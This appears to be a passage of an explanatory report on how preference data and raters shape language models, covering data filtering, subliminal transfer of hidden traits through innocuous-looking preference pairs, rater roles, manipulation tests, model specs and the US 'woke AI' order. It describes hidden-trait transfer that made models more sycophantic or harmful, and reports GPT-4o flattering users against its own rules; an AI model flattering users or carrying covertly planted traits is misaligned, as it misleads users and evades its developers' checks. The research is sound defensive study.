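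For most behaviours, removing the examples ranked most responsible reduced the behaviour no more than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Removing every bold mark from the training answers didn't reduce the share of the model's answers that used bold either.

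The methods worked in a test where the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A language model found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it flagged eliminated the harmful behaviour.

Rosser and Lee's best explanation is that many of the seven behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning, and that learning to act as an assistant brought them out, whichever examples the model learned from. A model trained only on coding problems also became more liberal and more inclined to present both sides. Similarly, Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before preference training. If this explanation is right, no small group of examples is responsible for these behaviours, and removing a few examples would not prevent them.

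Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. Goodfire's largest success with a problem nobody had planted also concerned refusals. A refusal is easy to distinguish from a compliant answer, and the model seems to have learned to refuse from particular fine-tuning examples. The evidence that removing data works is therefore strongest for refusals and much weaker for a political lean or a comforting tone. Rosser and Lee didn't test preference pairs, which might behave differently because each one shows the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

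### Leans carried by harmless-looking pairs

Searching for suspicious pairs would fail if the pairs responsible for a behaviour looked harmless. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers from another model that preferred them. The researchers had filtered out anything that seemed related to owls, and they called the effect subliminal learning.

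*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) showed that choices alone can carry such a preference. An ordinary model wrote the number lists, so the lists had no hidden bias. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, chose between them. Training on its choices made the first model favour that animal more than a control model did, and training on the reversed choices made it favour the animal less. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

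A person reading these pairs would see two meaningless lists and no reason to prefer either. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a related route, in which hidden traits pass through the scores an AI judge gives during training.

These experiments used artificial tasks, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect with ordinary preference data. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs from a public collection of about 740,000. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the trait they pass on. Yet training on them made models more sycophantic, or more inclined to other harmful behaviour, than training on a random subset. The effect also appeared in models unrelated to the one the researchers used to select the pairs.

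This is probably the hardest kind of bias to find by reading a dataset. It came from the choice of which pairs to keep, and someone who inspected them one at a time could reasonably approve them all. Developers routinely discard pairs for quality reasons, so a filter that relied on a biased model might conceivably bias the dataset by accident.

### Do human raters pass on hidden opinions?

In all these experiments, the hidden preference came from a language model. Another experiment used human ratings from PRISM to test whether people pass on their opinions in the same way. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs from each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. All the pairs came from neutral conversations, with no controversial topics. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of a small, half-billion-parameter model on each country's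 pairs.

The researchers then asked the four models questions from international opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of people in each country, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If neutral ratings passed national opinions on to the models, each model should have matched its own country best.

| Ratings used for training | Match with own country, minus average match with the other three |
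|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. All four models matched American and British opinion best, which suggests that the original model's leanings mattered more than the ratings.

The ratings may have had a slight effect on style. The model trained on American ratings used more colons, and the one trained on British ratings used more question marks. But only three of 22 measured features differed reliably, and a classifier for telling the two models' answers apart was 53% accurate, little better than guessing.

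This is only slightly reassuring about human raters. Six hundred pairs are far fewer than a commercial developer would use, and the Chilean and Mexican comparisons relied on fewer survey questions. National averages also hide large disagreements between people in the same country. Raters who shared a strong opinion might leave a clearer trace, and a larger model might pick it up better.

People may pass on less than models do because a human rater doesn't resemble the trained model as closely as another model can. In Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, the judge and the trained model were copies of each other, so they probably associated the same numbers with the same animals. But the effect in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* carried over to unrelated models, so a close match isn't always necessary.

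### What inspection can still find

Defenders of inspection can reply that a bias too small to notice in one pair may be detectable across thousands. Suppose that in 52% of 25,000 pairs, the chosen answer contains slightly more of some wording that a model associates with flattery. No single pair would look odd, but the margin of error on the whole set is only about 0.6 percentage points, so a count would reveal the bias if the inspectors knew which wording to count.

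Software may help with this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a tool that searched for a written instruction that would account for the pattern of choices in the dataset. On the selected pairs, it produced instructions that described the hidden trait, such as sycophancy, with random pairs used as a control. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identifies and prevents hidden transfer in fine-tuning examples without being told which trait to look for and without making the model worse at its task. Both tools were tested on traits that researchers had planted, so it isn't yet known how well they would find a bias that nobody knew about.

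Hidden transfer is also unreliable, which makes it a poor tool for producing a particular result. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether traits transfer through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Of five animal preferences, two transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a preference for whales transferred almost completely through a set of summaries, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

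A developer can also test whether a filter introduced a bias without knowing how the bias is hidden in the data. It can train one copy of a model on the pairs that the filter kept and another on an equally large random sample of the original pairs, then compare how they behave. If the first copy flatters users more, the filter is a likely cause, even if every pair looks harmless. This only works if the developer saved the pairs that the filter rejected.

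## When does shaping a model through its raters count as manipulation?

Even an audit that traced every bias to its source wouldn't show which biases were wrong. A developer who tells raters to favour answers that recommend seeing a doctor is deliberately shaping the model's values, as is one who tells them to favour a political party. Most people would call only the political rule manipulation. Its influence on the model isn't enough reason to object to it, because every judgement used in training influences the model.

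Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make clear what raters' judgements are for. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for raters, and a rule that is harmless in one role can ruin the data in another.

### Three roles for a rater

In the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. A rater should choose whatever the designers would have chosen, and the designers have no reason to defer to a rater they disagree with. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 work, in which the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They treated less than 75% agreement with their judgements as a reason to reject an applicant. On this model, raters corrupt the data when they substitute their own opinions for the designers', but a rule from the designers can't corrupt it because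 it only describes what they want.

In the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe or what their community finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work under this model because Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Ratings lose their value as evidence when they depend on something other than the matter in question, such as the designers' wishes.

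In the authority model, raters' judgements count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A lone contractor has no such authority. The raters would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to agree to respect their decisions. Dismissing dissenters, coaching raters with worked examples or overruling them would corrupt this process. So would an organiser who steered the result by choosing who judged what, even if every judgement were honest.

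These roles also affect how to interpret agreement between raters, a common quality check. Close agreement is a good sign if raters are extending the designers' judgement or reporting facts, but raters who represent a divided public ought to disagree.

### A rule against one side of a dispute

Suppose a country is divided over a carbon tax, and a developer tells its raters to mark down any answer that argues for one.

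Under the extension model, nothing has gone wrong with the data. Only raters who supported the tax and ignored the rule would corrupt it. People could still object that the trained model is partisan, but they would be objecting to the developer's values, not to how it used its raters.

The rule does much more damage if the ratings are supposed to be evidence. The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether an existing carbon tax has reduced emissions. Suppose a rater who judges freely picks the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time. If the designers have no idea which answer is right, they should put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the one the rater picks. A rater who follows the rule picks the answer against the tax whatever the facts are, so the odds stay at 1 to 1, and a thousand more such ratings wouldn't change them. The ratings would be equally useless as a poll of the raters'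 opinions, because they would only measure whether raters obeyed the rule.

Under the authority model, the rule takes the decision away from the people meant to make it. The same rule might be legitimate if a representative panel had adopted it. Coyne treats majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements, but notes that some philosophers are sceptical of it and that raters' discretion need not be unlimited. A panel that voted 55 to 45 to have the national chatbot mark down the minority's arguments would probably exceed any sensible limit on that discretion.

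Coyne thinks developers should choose the model of feedback that suits each kind of question, and collect the ratings for each kind separately. Judging factual accuracy requires evidence from people who know the subject, and judging offensiveness requires evidence about community standards. Designers can reasonably decide on style, since the product is theirs. For political controversies, Coyne recommends the authority model.

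There are arguments for leaving politics to the designers as well. A company has a reputation to protect and perhaps a right to free speech, and if it makes the decisions, everyone knows whom to blame. Coyne acknowledges these arguments but thinks binding input from the community is more responsible when the decisions affect so many people. That seems right as an ideal, but a chatbot with users around the world has no single public to sample, so somebody would have to decide whose debate over a carbon tax counts.

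### Four tests for manipulation

Coyne doesn't define manipulation. Secrecy alone isn't enough to identify it, because developers sometimes have innocent reasons for secrecy. They hide test questions among ordinary tasks, and they might withhold details of a rule about weapons so that users can't work around it. A published rule can still raise the same concern. China publishes the standard that requires raters to reject answers that harm the national image, but a user who asks about a protest doesn't get a fuller answer because of that.

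Another test is whether the developer departed from its stated purpose. OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, which flattered users although the company's own rules discouraged flattery, but this appears to have been a mistake. The test is also easy to pass if the purpose is vague. xAI told its tutors to "be unbiased", which rules out very little.

Whether someone had the authority to steer a model doesn't seem to settle whether they engaged in manipulation. The contractor who deliberately chose the worst answers lacked that authority, but so would a vendor's employee who noticed that a rating form had swapped the labels "better" and "worse" and corrected it without permission. The employee wouldn't have manipulated anyone. A developer has every right to write rules for its own model, but could still use that right to mislead the public.

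The last test is whether the answers harm users who rely on them. Flattering answers made people less willing to apologise after a conflict, so raters who sincerely like flattery can cause harm without manipulating anything. A secret rule could also do users some good, for instance if it marked down answers favouring a side that happened to be wrong about the facts.

It is also not necessarily harmful for a chatbot to change people's minds. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment in which talking about politics with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, though nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Stray argues that such a shift is acceptable if good arguments caused it and unacceptable if the model left out important information. A model trained to have no effect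 on votes would learn to withhold good arguments from people who ought to hear them.

A test that combines intention and deception seems to work better than any of the four tests. Under it, someone manipulates a model through its raters if they deliberately steer the raters' judgements and mislead the people who rely on those judgements about whose judgements they are. The saboteur deceives the developer, so sabotage counts. The flattery in GPT-4o doesn't count, because nobody intended it. The carbon tax rule counts if the developer tells the public that its raters judge freely, but not if the developer announces the rule.

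This is close to what Coyne calls misattribution, in which a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match how it uses them. A company might say that it trusted independent experts or a representative public when it had removed everyone who disagreed with it. The raters would then appear to share the blame for the model's mistakes, although the company had kept control. Coyne likens this to "agency laundering", a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham.

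The obvious objection to this test is that open propaganda passes it. Such propaganda may still be wrong for other reasons, particularly if users have no alternative. But it needs a different remedy from deception, because disclosure doesn't help when a powerful institution already imposes its opinions openly.

### Published specifications

OpenAI's main form of disclosure is its Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. If the published rules call for objectivity and a chatbot makes only the case against a carbon tax, users can cite a specific rule when they complain. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and the company says public feedback has led to many of them.

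The Spec, however, describes how the model should behave, not how OpenAI trains it. OpenAI says the document isn't a complete account of its training or of every internal policy. The October 2025 version adds that the public text may omit details but is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends (OpenAI, 2025), which readers have to take on trust. OpenAI also promises never to use a system prompt to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose, but this doesn't cover a rating manual, which can produce the same slant on its own.

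The revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also drops much of the detailed guidance on style. This may suit more capable models, but it gives outsiders less text for checking behaviour on matters such as length and tone, which raters' unstated tastes strongly influence.

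Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one, which he considers a solid document. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Difficult cases are where readers most need help telling whether a model's behavior is intended.

Other developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents, though *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes beyond voluntary publication by committing the companies that sign it to describe the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its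 system prompt, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. This list also covers intended behaviour but not what raters were told.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including whether they publish the instructions given to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and xAI scored 14. Part of the fall in the average may reflect new questions and newly included companies, but OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

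### Asking the public

Publishing a rule doesn't give the public any say in it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

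The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI points out that the model doing the ranking had already learned from human preferences, which could partly explain why it agreed with participants. The company also chose the prompts, and participants had to read English.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, which went to internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public preferences but had no authority, since the company could refuse the proposals. They were also not a representative sample of the world's population.

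OpenAI has a reasonable defence for keeping the final decision. People who rank answers to one prompt don't see the effect of giving millions of users the same kind of answer, and a permissive rule that looks harmless in one conversation might allow political persuasion on a huge scale. But the company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it lists legitimacy among the study's limitations because so much of the process was automated. The survey would be misattribution only if OpenAI claimed that the public had decided, which it didn't.

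A stronger form of public input would let outsiders write the rules. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, a group chosen to be representative picks the principles, and a language model applies them. The developer still decides whom to invite and how to train on the result.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes judging the answers instead of the process that produced them. By his standard, "maximum equal approval," an answer on a controversial subject is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would approve of it, and both sides would approve equally. He compares this to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

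Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define it formally. If $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ are the two sides' approval of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the neutral answer is

$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(x)} \big|\, s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \,\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers for which no alternative gains approval from one side without losing approval from the other. The formula picks the answer on that frontier with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The following approval scores for answers about a carbon tax are invented.

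| Answer | Supporters of the tax | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Argues against the tax | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Gives both sides' arguments | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Declining to answer produces no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the balanced answer.

This method has an advantage over ordinary ratings when most raters are on the same side. If 80% of raters supported the tax, the one-sided answer supporting it would have an average approval of 0.71 and the balanced answer just under 0.70, so a developer who trained on the average would reward the one-sided answer. Maximum equal approval measures each side separately, so the mix of raters makes no difference. It could also reveal the effect of the rule against the tax to people who hadn't seen the manual, because supporters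 would approve of the model's answers much less than opponents would.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, including abortion and gun control. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from different chatbots. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, two arguing for opposite sides and one giving each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it.

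On every issue, at least one answer had high approval from both sides. The balanced answer was the most neutral more often than any other type. Its average approval differed by less than 5% between the sides and was less than 10% below that of an answer that took people's own side. A company might therefore lose few customers by being even-handed. The chatbots' ordinary answers got more approval from liberals on average, except for Grok's, which leaned different ways on different issues.

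The definition covers disputes about values, such as whether to have a carbon tax, but not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues chose their issues accordingly. Many real arguments combine values and facts, and someone has to separate them. People can also approve of an answer that leaves out an argument they have never heard. A poor score shows that an answer is lopsided, but not whether a rule, the raters' politics or pretraining caused this.

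*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) rejects true neutrality as a goal and describes eight ways to approximate it, each of which sacrifices some other quality, such as usefulness, safety or fairness. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and some to all the AI systems in use, where chatbots with different leanings might balance each other. Stray and colleagues would rather have some sources that both sides trust than rival sources for hostile camps, though they accept that there are good arguments for chatbots designed for advocacy.

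### What the US government asks its suppliers

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This rule depends on both intention and concealment, much as the test for manipulation above does.

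A secret rule against one side of the carbon tax debate would clearly break this requirement. Whether an agency would find out depends on what suppliers have to disclose. The order lets them show their ideological judgements through a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

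Agencies must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If an agency thinks it needs more, it can ask about system prompts, content filters, training activities that affect accuracy, tests for bias and their methods, and changes made by resellers.

Neither list mentions the instructions given to raters. The closest item is training activities. Agencies can also ask about any training or development done outside the United States, which might reveal that people abroad rated the model's answers, but not what instructions they were given. A supplier could therefore provide everything on both lists without showing anyone its rating manual.

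Supporters of the policy can point to the incidents the order describes. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but would make them for other races. The government has a legitimate interest in accurate tools, and the order affects only what it buys, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. The order also lets suppliers take different approaches and tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that OMB's director, Russell Vought, presented the guidance as a way to increase trust in AI.

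Critics can reply that the order itself favours one side. The only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A nervous supplier might tell its raters to mark down any mention of systemic racism, and that rule would penalise one side of a political dispute. Defenders have a fair answer on the wording, since the ban covers partisan judgements of every kind and OMB's version of the principle leaves out the reference to diversity, but how agencies apply it will matter more.

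Other criticisms concern enforcement. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Stray and colleagues describe companies' own neutrality tests as opaque, and note that the tests neither define terms such as "bias" rigorously nor ask people to judge the answers. But demanding every training document could drive suppliers away or expose trade secrets, and agencies that buy through resellers may be unable to get those documents.

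OMB's longer list gives only examples, so an agency could ask a supplier for its rating manual. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.
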